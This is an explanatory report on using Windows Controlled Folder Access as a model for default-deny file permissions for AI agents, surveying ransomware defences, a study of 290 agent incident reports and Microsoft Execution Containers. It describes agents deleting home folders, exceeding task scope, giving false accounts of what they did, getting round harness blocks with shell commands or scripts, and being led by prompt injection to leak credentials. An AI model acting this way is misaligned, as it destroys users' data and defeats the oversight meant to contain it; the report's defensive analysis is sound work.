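# Windows Controlled Folder Access as a model for default-deny file permissions for AI agents

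## What Controlled Folder Access does and how well it has worked

Controlled Folder Access is a Microsoft Windows security feature that stops untrusted programs from changing files in protected folders, such as a user's Documents and Pictures. Microsoft introduced it in 2017 as a defence against ransomware. Most programs never need to change a person's photos or letters, so Windows can block such changes by default and make exceptions for those that do.

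The same approach might help to control AI agents. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools, may read, edit or delete dozens of files during one task, often while the user is doing something else, whereas a word processor changes the file its user has open. The Windows feature's usefulness as a model for agents depends partly on how it works and partly on how well it has served its original purpose.

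### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that usually encrypts the files on a victim's computer with a randomly generated key, sends the key to the attacker, and displays a note demanding money for it. This description comes from *Defensive Technology*, a post on the blog text/plain by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender. The first ransomware appeared in 1989, according to *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (Song, Karanam and colleagues, 2023). In 2017 the WannaCry outbreak hit around 230,000 computers in 150 countries, and three million computers encountered ransomware that year, according to Microsoft's *A worthy upgrade* (2018). Victims who pay the ransom recover only 65% of their data on average, according to a figure cited by Song and colleagues. In April 2026 Check Point Research reported that a single ransomware operation, The Gentlemen, was publicly claiming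 more than 320 victims.

Ransomware can encrypt a user's files without any special privileges. Ordinary Windows file permissions are based on user accounts, so they stop one person from altering another person's files. But a program runs under the account of the user who starts it and can change whatever that user can change. Windows therefore has little basis for distinguishing a malicious program encrypting a folder of photos from a photo editor saving its work.

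Antivirus software tries to close this gap by recognising malicious programs, but it misses some. Song and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of the victims of successful attacks were running up-to-date protection at the time. This finding explains the interest in a defence that doesn't need to recognise malware, though it doesn't measure how often antivirus software fails, because it leaves out the attacks that the software stopped.

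### Introduction and availability

Microsoft released Controlled Folder Access to volunteer testers on 28 June 2017, a month after WannaCry (*Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 16232 for PC*, 2017). It reached the general public that October in a Windows 10 update. It is now part of Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server from 2012 R2 onward.

Controlled Folder Access is off by default. Microsoft's *Enable controlled folder access* lists the administrator setting as "Disable (Default)", which lets every program change files in the folders the feature would otherwise protect. Turning it on requires administrator rights. It also depends on Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, so people whose main antivirus comes from another company cannot use it. Microsoft advises organisations to begin in audit mode, in which Windows records the changes it would have blocked but allows them.

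Tom Morgan of the British consumer group Which? explains in *This setting on your Windows computer can protect you from hackers* that Controlled Folder Access is left off because it could block software that people rely on, for example by unexpectedly stopping a legitimate program from saving a file.

### The rule

When the feature is on, Windows allows an operation on a file if the operation is a read, or the file lies outside the protected folders, or the program is trusted. Any one of these is enough. Let *o* be the operation, *f* the file and *p* the program, and let *F* be the set of files in protected folders and *T* the set of trusted programs. Then:

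allow(*o*, *f*, *p*) ⇔ (*o* is a read) or (*f* ∉ *F*) or (*p* ∈ *T*)

Turning the formula round gives the cases that Windows refuses:

refuse(*o*, *f*, *p*) ⇔ (*o* is a change) and (*f* ∈ *F*) and (*p* ∉ *T*)

A "change" here includes deleting a file as well as writing to it. A driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the rule by removing write permission from the program's request. The driver only removes permissions, so a program must still satisfy the ordinary account-based ones. Windows also blocks untrusted programs from writing directly to the disk, which would let them bypass the folder check.

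Suppose Ana downloads a little-used program for resizing photos, and it tries to overwrite C:\Users\Ana\Pictures\beach.jpg. The Pictures folder is protected, and Windows blocks changes there by programs it has no grounds to trust, so the write fails. The program gets an error, and Ana sees a notification that Windows has blocked an unauthorised change. Windows does not ask her whether to allow the write. To make the program work, she has to open the security settings, add it to the list of allowed programs, and run it again.

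Microsoft's *Controlled folder access (CFA) demonstrations (block ransomware)* lets administrators test the feature with a harmless program that tries to encrypt the files in one folder. The program encrypts the files if the feature is off, but if it is on and the folder is on the list of protected folders, a notification should appear about five seconds after the program starts.

Ana's program could still read every photo in the folder, send copies to a stranger, and overwrite anything she keeps in a folder that is not on the list. Lawrence compares Controlled Folder Access to a bouncer who keeps questionable programs from breaking anything. That fits better than Microsoft's comparison at launch, quoted in HotHardware's *Windows 10 Fall Creators Update Controlled Folder Access Nullifies Ransomware Attacks*, to keeping "your crown jewels in a safe whose key only you hold", because a safe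 would also keep people from looking at the jewels.

Microsoft has not always described the rule in the same way. Its June 2017 announcement mentioned notifications for an app "blacklisted by the feature", which suggests a list of bad programs, with all others let through. Its current documentation, *Protect important folders with controlled folder access*, describes a list of trusted programs, with all others kept out of the protected folders. A program gets onto the trusted list through its reputation or because someone adds it. The difference matters because a list of bad programs would have the same weakness as antivirus software. Users' experience fits the current description, because Windows has blocked ordinary commercial software that nobody had classed as malicious.

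### Agents, default deny and least privilege

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent can act because its developers have connected a model to tools. The model chooses the steps towards a task that someone gave it, and requests each step with a tool call, such as a request to edit a file or run a command. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, checks the tool call against any permission rules and runs it. If a user asks an agent to sort a folder of holiday photos by date, the model might issue a tool call to list the folder, then one for each file to be moved, and the harness would run them one by one.

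Two computer security principles are relevant to what an agent should be able to do with files. Default deny means a system refuses access unless something has explicitly allowed it. Least privilege means a program or person gets only the access its task needs.

Controlled Folder Access denies by default only when an untrusted program tries to make changes in a listed folder. Windows still allows everything else by default. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the nervous system, recommends a stricter rule against ransomware, under which no application runs until a security team has approved it. That rule would have stopped Ana's photo program from starting. Microsoft chose a milder rule that lets unknown programs run but limits the harm they can do to certain files.

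The feature does less well on least privilege. The condition *p* ∈ *T* does not depend on the file, so a program that Windows trusts can change files in all the protected folders, whatever it needs them for. If someone allows a drawing program so that it can save pictures, it can also rewrite tax returns. TweakTown's *This Windows security feature protects Documents from ransomware* warns that allowing an app gives it "free rein" over protected folders. This coarseness does little harm with ransomware, which has no legitimate need for any of the files and should stay off the list. Deciding whether to allow an agent is harder, because an agent is useful for its ability to reach many files, and the ones it needs change with each task.

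### Tests against ransomware

The most specific public test of the feature took place in the week after its release. BleepingComputer (2017), a technology news site, ran it against four real ransomware samples, variants of the Locky, CryptoMix, HiddenTear and BTCWare families. None of them managed to encrypt files in the protected folders. They still encrypted files in other folders and displayed their ransom notes, because the feature blocks individual changes and does not shut down the program that attempts them. BleepingComputer recommended the feature to everyone but described it as a way to protect data, not a full defence against ransomware.

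Four successes out of four is a small sample. If the four were a random draw from all ransomware, a true failure rate as high as 53% would still be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level (since 0.47^4 is about 0.05). That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Controlled Folder Access applies the same rule to every program it does not trust. A plain attempt to overwrite a protected file should fail for a fifth sample for the same reason it failed for the first four. Antivirus software, by contrast, judges each program separately and can get one right and the next wrong. The main uncertainty is about ransomware designed to get round the rule. The feature was only a week old, so the developers behind these samples had little reason to try.

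Other reports add little. Help Net Security's *Is the Windows 10 controlled folder access anti-ransomware feature any good?* repeats BleepingComputer's result and mentions that others have confirmed it, but doesn't name them or give any numbers. Petri's *Controlled Folder Access in Windows 10 FCU*, a hands-on review from November 2017, refers to independent testing against Locky, which may well be the same test. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a page on the feature, *Windows Controlled Folder Access*, but states that it does not endorse any commercial product or vouch for the effectiveness of what it lists.

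Larger tests of other ransomware defences exist. Song and colleagues tested eight commercial antivirus programs against 20 real ransomware samples from 20 families active between 2015 and 2020. They unpacked each sample on a machine with an antivirus program installed, waited to see whether the program reacted, and ran the ransomware if it did not. They concluded that antivirus software detects generic signs of malice but is insensitive to encryption, which does the damage. This indirectly supports a rule that restricts writes, since such a rule covers encryption whatever else the program does, but it is not evidence that Microsoft's version of the rule works.

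Researchers have bypassed this type of protection. The security company Nyotron showed that ransomware running from an ordinary user account could replace files in protected folders. Both Nyotron and Microsoft told GeekWire that they knew of no attacks using this method. In *Cut-and-Mouse and Ghost Control*, Genç, Lenzini and Sgandurra (2021) used malware to control programs that antivirus software already trusted, and bypassed the anti-ransomware protection in all 29 antivirus programs they tested.

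The evidence suggests that the rule stops ransomware that makes no effort to evade it, but skilled attackers can get round it. No public study seems to have followed real computers with the feature on and compared them with similar computers without it, so how often it has saved files in practice is unknown.

### Legitimate programs blocked

Microsoft acknowledges in *Use controlled folder access* that Windows will occasionally treat a safe app as harmful. How often this happens is hard to establish, but reports began at once. Russell Smith, who reviewed the feature for Petri, switched it on and immediately got a warning that Windows had blocked Snagit, a popular screenshot program, from making changes in Documents. In April 2018, a user on Microsoft's support forum complained in *Controlled Folder Access* (2018) that two of Microsoft's own products, the Windows Snipping Tool and Visual Studio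 Code, could not save to protected folders. The technical support blog urtech.ca (2025) still described false blocks, and attributed them to a design that blocks apps before establishing whether they are safe.

Some blocks are very hard for users to understand. Lawrence tells of engineers at Microsoft who found that running almost any command-line tool set off a warning, even ping, which only checks whether another computer responds over the network. It took a specialist diagnostic program to trace the warnings to a graphics driver, which was opening the disk for writing as each tool shut down. Windows attributed the driver's action to the tool. Organisations have met a similar problem with management software that inserts its own code into other programs. In *Evaluate controlled folder access*, Microsoft suggests exempting that software from antivirus checks or asking its vendor to sign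 all of its files.

People respond to false blocks by allowing more programs or turning the feature off, and both weaken the protection. In *Controlled Folder Access more trouble than it is worth*, a user on the AskWoody forum described turning the feature on for four computers and then, one by one, turning it off on all of them. The user had expected the blocks to become less frequent once the usual programs were allowed, but they never did.

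These are anecdotes, and people with a problem are more likely to post than people without one. A better measurement would count wrongful blocks per program across a set of common legitimate programs, or per week across a group of ordinary users. Nobody appears to have published one. For agents, this gap is more serious than the shortage of ransomware tests. An agent makes many legitimate file changes in an hour, so a rate of wrongful blocks that a person could tolerate in a photo editor might make an agent useless.

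### Adoption

Public adoption figures are also missing, including from Microsoft's documentation, but indirect signs suggest that only a small share of computers run with the feature on. People have to find the setting, have administrator rights and use Defender. Portcullis Labs, a security research group that examined the feature soon after its release, expected little use in large businesses, which had already spent heavily on other antivirus products, though Defender's place in those companies may have changed since. BleepingComputer described the feature as live for millions of users, but it was counting everyone who could switch it on.

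If few people use Controlled Folder Access, criminals have little reason to work on evading it, so an absence of known attacks against it is weak evidence of its strength. Ransomware authors would presumably give it more attention if Microsoft turned it on for everyone.

### A layer of defence, not a boundary

Microsoft does not treat Controlled Folder Access as a security boundary. *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which sets out which flaws the company undertakes to fix, defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of areas with different levels of trust. Examples include the separation between users and the isolation of a virtual machine. Microsoft intends to issue a security update when someone finds a serious way through one of these boundaries.

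Elsewhere in the document, Microsoft lists Controlled Folder Access as a defence-in-depth feature, one that adds protection but may have limitations by design that keep it from fully stopping a threat. By default, Microsoft does not issue security updates for bypasses of such features, and it pays no rewards to researchers who report bypasses of Controlled Folder Access. It applied this policy to Nyotron's finding. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the technique was not a security issue but indicated that the company might address it in a future version of Windows.

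Microsoft's argument for the policy is that bypassing a defence-in-depth feature achieves nothing by itself, because the attacker must first have broken through a real security boundary or tricked the user into running something. This is reasonable for ransomware, since the feature is meant for when all other defences have failed. The argument does not apply well to AI agents. The user has already put the agent on the computer, and it can damage files by mistake, with no attacker involved. A rule about which files the agent may change would often be the main protection against such mistakes, so it would need the kind of commitment that Microsoft reserves for its security boundaries.

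## How AI agents damage and leak files

AI agents have overwritten people's work, deleted their photos and leaked their passwords. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of such cases and draws on 290 public reports. ("YOLO", short for "you only live once", is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking permission.) Zhong, Liao and colleagues used the results to design YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them.

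### The 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of them (205) are GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests posted on a code-sharing site. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software flaws (11). They cover 13 harnesses, mostly for programming: Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32), Copilot (28) and eight others (35). Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

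The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent. The other 83 were weaknesses, flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. To label the reports, the researchers read 100 themselves, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. Their figures on harm cover the incidents and exploits, 207 in total, but leave out reports that lack the relevant detail.

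Writing to files was the most common form of harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, at 17%. Overwriting a file can destroy as much as deleting it. Agents replaced working code with placeholder text, emptied files, and substituted invented data for real data.

In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the user starts the agent: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets. Agents often have a legitimate reason to leave the project folder, such as reading a program's settings or installing software, but they also leave it without one. In *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project*, a forum user describes asking an agent to fix some compilation errors, after which it began searching the whole home folder. The user noticed only because macOS began showing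 permission prompts for personal folders.

Of the cases with a known outcome, 23% ended in total, permanent loss of the data and 17% in partial loss. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. Programmers tend to keep their code in version control, software that stores earlier versions of files, so people whose agents work on letters and photos may fare worse.

In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the damage and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by making up recovery steps. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved an agent silently sending login details to an outsider. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people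 cannot report damage they have not seen.

### Causes

Zhong and colleagues also assigned the causes of all 290 reports to the model, the harness or the user. The counts overlap because one report can have several causes.

| Source of the failure | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong action | 130 | An agent deleted a folder that the user had asked it to rename |
| | Unfollowed instructions | 56 | An agent discarded three days of saved work, using a command that the user's written rules prohibited |
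| | Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led an agent to send login details to an attacker |
| Harness (218) | Guardrail failure | 147 | The harness refused to open a file, so the agent read it with a different command |
| | Rigid policy | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| User (105) | Automatic approval | 80 | An agent running without approval prompts deleted everything on a computer, including itself |
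| | Uninformative approval prompt | 31 | A prompt displayed only the first of several commands that it was asking the user to approve |

The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports of wrong actions, went beyond the scope of the task in 50, and used a tool incorrectly in 27. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because the command line treats an unquoted "~" as shorthand for that folder.

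Written instructions were a weak safeguard. Models ignored them in 38 reports. In 28, the harness dropped the instructions from the text available to the model while condensing a long session, a problem that a better model would not solve by itself.

The guardrail failures are the most relevant to designing file permissions. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file-handling tools, but the agent could do the same thing with a shell command. In 52, a filter checked the wording of commands but missed their effect on files. Another 41 involved a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the files and network addresses a process can reach. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, and others allowed harm to the files inside them.

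More reports involve the harness than the model, but stricter harnesses would not necessarily have prevented most of the harm. Some of the 218 reports complain that sandboxes were too strict and stopped people from building or testing their software. Fixed rules can also allow too much for one task and too little for the next. Users then turn protection off, or approve everything because they pay less attention after repeated prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. Users of Controlled Folder Access reacted to false blocks in much the same way.

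These figures do not give the rate at which agents damage files, because public reports do not include the number of sessions or tool calls in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code has 97 reports to Copilot's 28, but that may be because it has more users, or users who file more bug reports, rather than because it is more dangerous. The sample also overrepresents programmers, since 71% of it comes from GitHub, and cases striking enough for someone to write up. The 21 reports of prompt injection partly reflect what security researchers chose to test.

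### Four reasons for a dangerous action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Anthropic's engineers, lists four reasons an agent takes dangerous actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent works towards the user's goal but takes steps the user would not approve. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

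An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It might treat a shared resource as one that exists only for testing. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent copied 110 sensitive legal documents and then deleted the originals. The documents were lost because the agent had copied only empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud.

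Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. It works because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. In one demonstration in the study, a web page contained hidden instructions for an agent running on Google's Gemini model. The agent used a shell command to get round a restriction and read a file of login details, then sent the contents to a website the attacker controlled.

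In this classification, a misaligned model is one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gave no example and wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests each new model for it. The false accounts in 11% of the reports show that a user cannot rely on an agent's account of what it did, but they do not show that the agent had its own goal.

Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This favours rules like the Windows one, which apply regardless of why a program is trying to change a file. Choosing which actions to block is difficult because the same command to delete old branches is correct if the user wanted them gone and harmful if not.

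Newer models do not necessarily behave better in this respect. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's safety tests, that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates remained low.

### A deleted home folder

One of the best-documented losses of personal files involved GPT-5.6. On 10 July 2026, a day after the model's release, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder. He was running the model's Sol version in a high-autonomy mode of OpenAI's Codex.

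According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the agent was carrying out a cleanup task. A sub-agent that the main agent had started to review work got the value of $HOME wrong and ran "rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox". $HOME holds the location of the user's home folder, where a Mac keeps documents, pictures and most other personal files. The "rm -rf" command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the Trash. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted a large amount.

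OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access and were running it without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point $HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. If the change to $HOME fails, a command to delete $HOME deletes the real home folder.

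Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said it happened extremely rarely but should not happen even in full-access mode. The claim of rarity is hard to assess without the number of sessions. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, a second-hand account, reports that OpenAI later changed Codex so that deletion commands check their target first.

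Other users have reported similar losses. Joey Kudish, a developer, said that GPT-5.6 Sol completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested (eWeek, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). A sub-agent received a wrong path and started deleting files from his home folder. He restored the files from backups. His case combines overeager behaviour with an honest mistake, so the categories can overlap. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student reports losing 700 GB from the computer's main drive after asking an earlier model to remove unnecessary project files.

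Other companies' models have made similar errors, including two reported by Tom's Hardware. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent mistook a home folder for a temporary backup. In *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor lost a year of lecture notes.

Users may have almost no time to stop an agent that is deleting files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it had covered the agent's commands, a rule like the Windows one would have blocked each deletion in a protected folder, whatever the agent was trying to do.

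### Agents and ransomware compared

Ransomware is an unknown program with a hostile purpose, whereas an agent is usually a program the user chose, acting on a misunderstanding. A cleanup task, for example, normally involves deleting something, but the agent on Shumer's computer chose the wrong folder.

Ransomware and AI agents both do harm mainly by changing files. Overwriting and deletion make up 83% of the harm in the study, so a rule that restricts changes targets the right operations, although it would not prevent the leaks that make up the other 17%. Deciding which folders to protect is harder. Harm occurred outside the project folder in 42% of cases, which implies that the other 58% involved harm only inside it, where the agent usually needs permission to write. Blocking access to Documents and Pictures would not have saved those files. The damage is also hard to recognise from the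 agent's behaviour. Ransomware encrypts files in bulk, which few legitimate programs do, but an agent that ruins a file may be using the same editing tool it used correctly a minute earlier.

The attacker's key may restore files that ransomware has encrypted, but a user whose agent deletes or overwrites a file depends on backups, version control or recovery software.

The threat from AI agents is most like ransomware in prompt injection, where an attacker gives a hostile purpose to a program the user trusts. Ransomware developers bypass defences deliberately, but an agent may do so even without an attacker, because it tries another method when the first one fails. In one report in the study, Codex's harness blocked the standard command for deleting files, and the agent deleted them with a Python script instead.

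## Where access is checked

Controlled Folder Access checks whether a program may change a file when the program tries to open it. Developers of an AI agent can place a check at the same point, or earlier, after the model proposes a step but before the step runs. Earlier checks are easier to build, but they have to predict what the step will do to the user's files.

### A write request in Windows

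Programs write to a disk through Windows. When Ana's photo program tries to overwrite beach.jpg, it sends Windows a request to open the file, specifying the type of access it needs, such as read, write or delete. The request goes to the kernel, which passes it through a series of drivers before it reaches the file system, which tracks where each file is on the disk. Some of these drivers are filter drivers, which can inspect, alter or refuse a request. Antivirus programs use filter drivers to scan files as other programs open them.

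A Microsoft Defender filter driver called WDFilter enforces Controlled Folder Access. According to Lawrence's post on text/plain, it checks requests involving protected folders and removes the write permission from those that come from untrusted programs, such as Ana's.

The WDFilter driver is a good place to check access because nearly every request to open a file passes through it, whether the request comes from a save button, a script or a typed command. Ordinary programs cannot alter the driver because Windows keeps them out of the kernel's memory. The check also does not depend on how a program came to attempt a write, which is useful for agents because nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might go about a task.

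### Other names for a file, and direct access to the disk

One file can have several names. For compatibility with old software, Windows can give a folder with a long name a short one, so "Program Files" is also "PROGRA~1". A program can also refer to a folder on the same computer as if it were on a network. If WDFilter only compared the text of a request with the list of protected folders, an untrusted program could get past it by using a different name. The driver therefore has to work out which file each name refers to.

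A program with enough privileges can also avoid using file names by opening the disk itself and overwriting the places where a file's contents are stored. When WDFilter blocks such an attempt, Windows has no folder to name, so it displays a notification that it blocked the program from "making changes to memory", which Lawrence concedes may be confusing. Microsoft's engineers kept getting this warning from ping.

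A file check for agents has to protect a folder under every name that refers to it, not only the name used in the rule. It also needs some way to handle programs that bypass the file system.

### Audit mode and the event log

Windows records blocked actions in its security app's protection history and in the system's event log, which administrators can search. In audit mode, the log records what Windows would have blocked, so an organisation can run it for a few weeks, find the legitimate programs in the log, allow them, and then start blocking. Administrators can turn on audit mode across many computers with Microsoft's management tools, Intune and Group Policy.

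A developer could use a similar log to decide what access an agent needs, by letting it do a typical task and writing rules based on which files it changed. These rules would be less reliable than rules for conventional software, because a photo editor changes much the same kinds of files every week, while an agent that edited a website on Monday may be sorting invoices on Tuesday. Audit mode also provides no protection while it is on.

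### Three places to check an agent

When a tool call affects a file, the harness either changes the file itself or starts a shell, which interprets typed commands and may start other programs. Developers can check calls to the harness's own file tools, the text of shell commands, or the operations that the resulting programs attempt.

**Rules on built-in file tools.** Most harnesses give the model dedicated tools for reading and editing files. Each call includes the file's path, so the harness can check it against a list of permitted folders before running the call. For example, if a user has barred the agent from a folder called Taxes, the harness can refuse a call to edit a file there.

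This check is simple and precise, but it applies only to the tools that the harness controls. An agent that also has a shell can change the same file with a command, which was the problem in 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The harness also has to handle alternative names for the same location. For instance, a link inside a permitted folder may lead to Taxes, and a rule that checks only the text of the path would allow the edit.

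**Filters on the text of shell commands.** A harness can also search each command for signs of danger, such as an instruction to delete a folder, and refuse to run it or ask the user. But the text of a command often does not determine its effect, which can also depend on the folder in which it runs, the values of variables, and the contents of any script it starts. The deletion on Matt Shumer's computer happened because a variable did not have the value the agent intended. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the command may contain only the script's name.

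Better filters would catch more of these cases but not all of them. A theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will change a given file. A filter can avoid this problem by permitting only a short list of commands known to be harmless. This is safer than blocking a list of dangerous commands, for the same reason that a list of trusted programs is safer than a list of known malware. But a coding agent has to run the software it is working on, and that software can do anything, so a list short enough to be safe would stop much of the agent's work.

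The harness can instead have the operating system run a command in a **sandbox**, within set limits. The operating system checks each file the command tries to open and applies the same limits to any program the command starts. These checks don't depend on how the command is worded. If a sandbox allows changes only in the project folder, an attempt to delete the home folder fails whether it comes from a plain command, a script or a variable with the wrong value.

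Several companies already ship agents with sandboxes. According to *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), OpenAI's command-line version of Codex uses sandboxing features built into macOS and Linux, while Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs the agent in a complete Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

A sandbox cannot protect files that the agent has permission to change, and it does not restrict programs that run outside it. Some harnesses might run shell commands in a sandbox but run their own editing tools outside it, in which case those tools need separate rules.

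| Check | What it examines | What it misses | Could the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on built-in file tools | The tool and the file location in a tool call | The same change made through the shell | Yes, if it can edit the harness's settings |
| Filter on shell commands | The text of a command | Effects that depend on scripts, variables or other programs | Yes, if it can edit the settings; it can also reword the command |
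| Operating-system sandbox | Each attempt to open a file from inside the sandbox | Harm in permitted folders, and anything that runs outside the sandbox | Not from inside, if the policy is stored out of its reach |
| Controlled Folder Access | Each request to open a protected file or the disk for writing | Reads, unlisted folders and trusted programs | Only with administrator rights |

The last column matters because an agent may try another method when the first one fails. A harness runs under the user's account and usually keeps its rules in ordinary files. An agent that can write to those files can loosen its own restrictions, whether an attacker told it to or the restrictions were blocking its task. A program inside a sandbox cannot lift the operating system's limits. But the harness has to read the sandbox's policy from somewhere the agent cannot write to, or the agent could change the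 limits for its next run.

Microsoft reached a similar view with Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes two unsatisfactory options. Human review limits how much the agent can do alone, while permanent login credentials leave it free to act but increase the risk. As a compromise, the team moved control from the model to the software environment around it.

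### Microsoft Execution Containers

In 2026 Microsoft built a version of this idea for Windows called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which runs an agent's code in a sandbox according to a policy that a developer or administrator has written. Microsoft released an early preview with public source code in June and made the product generally available on 7 October.

The policy is a declaration of what the code may use, including files, network addresses and parts of the user interface such as the clipboard. For files, Microsoft describes two main lists in the preview's documentation, one of locations that the code may only read and one of locations that it may read and change. If *R* is the set of files on the read-only list and *W* the set on the read-write list, the rule for an operation *o* on a file *f* is:

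allow(*o*, *f*) ⇔ (*f* ∈ *W*) or (*o* is a read and *f* ∈ *R*)

Controlled Folder Access protects files from changes only if they are in a protected folder. Under the default-deny rule for agents, an agent can't read or change a file that is on neither list. The rule also has no condition for trusted programs, because each policy applies to one workload and already describes what that workload may do.

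Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the repository that holds the site's code, and to use the tools for building and testing it. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it should not change it. Without a sandbox, the agent might edit the server configuration as the quickest way to finish, and break the site. With MXC, the repository goes on the read-write list and the server configuration on the read-only list, so an attempt to edit the configuration should fail whether it comes from the model, a plugin or a generated script.

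Controlled Folder Access cannot express this policy, because a program Windows trusts can change files in every protected folder. The agent in Microsoft's example is not malicious. Microsoft points out that the edit can seem reasonable from the agent's side and still go beyond what the developer meant to permit, which is the overeager behaviour Anthropic's engineers described.

#### Process isolation

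MXC offers several kinds of container. The lightest is process isolation, which runs code inside the user's own Windows session but restricts the files and network addresses it can reach. Microsoft's June announcement, *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), recommends it for coding agents, which run many short commands and need quick responses. GitHub's command-line Copilot, an early adopter, uses process isolation to restrict the code it generates and runs.

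Holmwood worked out how this happens from the June source code. MXC gives the container its own security identity, which starts with almost no access, then grants that identity access to the locations in the policy. It creates the new process suspended and lets it run only once the restrictions are in force. The process also gets a fresh set of environment variables, so it does not inherit values that exist only in the program that started it.

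How Windows applied the file lists depended on the computer. In the strongest method, MXC passed the whole policy to Windows, which set up the sandbox in one step. Where Windows did not support that, the standard version of MXC added entries for the container's identity to the permissions on the user's real folders, then removed them afterwards. A crash could leave some entries behind, so it recorded each one and removed any that remained when it next started. Both methods restrict access when a program tries to open a file, as WDFilter does, but MXC relies on Windows permissions for a special identity instead of Defender's list of trusted programs.

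#### Session isolation and virtual machines

Session isolation separates the agent further from the user by running it in a separate Windows session under its own account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. The agent does not inherit access to the user's personal folders, so MXC must share each one it needs. Microsoft intends this for agents that work alongside a person for long periods.

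Sharing folders brought back the problem of alternative names. In the preview, sharing a folder shared everything inside it, so a policy that named a whole drive would have exposed nearly all of the computer. MXC's developers added a filter that silently dropped requests to share drives and certain system folders. The filter compared text without looking up which folder a name referred to. Holmwood quotes a code comment that calls the filter an emergency measure and lists what it did not cover, including short names, links and network-style names. The risk was limited because the policy's author would have had to use one of these names deliberately. The developers wanted Windows itself to replace the filter with narrower sharing.

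For riskier work, Microsoft is developing small virtual machines that start quickly. Programs in a process container share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let them out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps keep it separate. One reason Microsoft gives for wanting this is that research shows language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) lists the small virtual machines as still experimental in October.

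#### What MXC covers

Developers can use MXC to contain a single command, a plugin, the harness or the entire agent, and the protection depends on which they choose. In a demonstration on Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the company Simular uses MXC to confine an agent's shell commands to one workspace and block writes outside it. This closes the gap left by rules on built-in tools. If the harness edits files directly, however, it has to check those edits itself or run its editing tools in the container. Containing the entire agent covers both shell commands and direct edits, but the policy must also permit whatever the harness needs in order to run.

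MXC also restricts only the code that a developer or administrator runs through it. Controlled Folder Access, once a user turns it on, applies to every program on the computer, whether or not the program's developer has heard of it. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to let organisations manage MXC's process containers through Intune "soon", which should give them more control over its use. A home user who installs an agent that does not use MXC gets no benefit from it.

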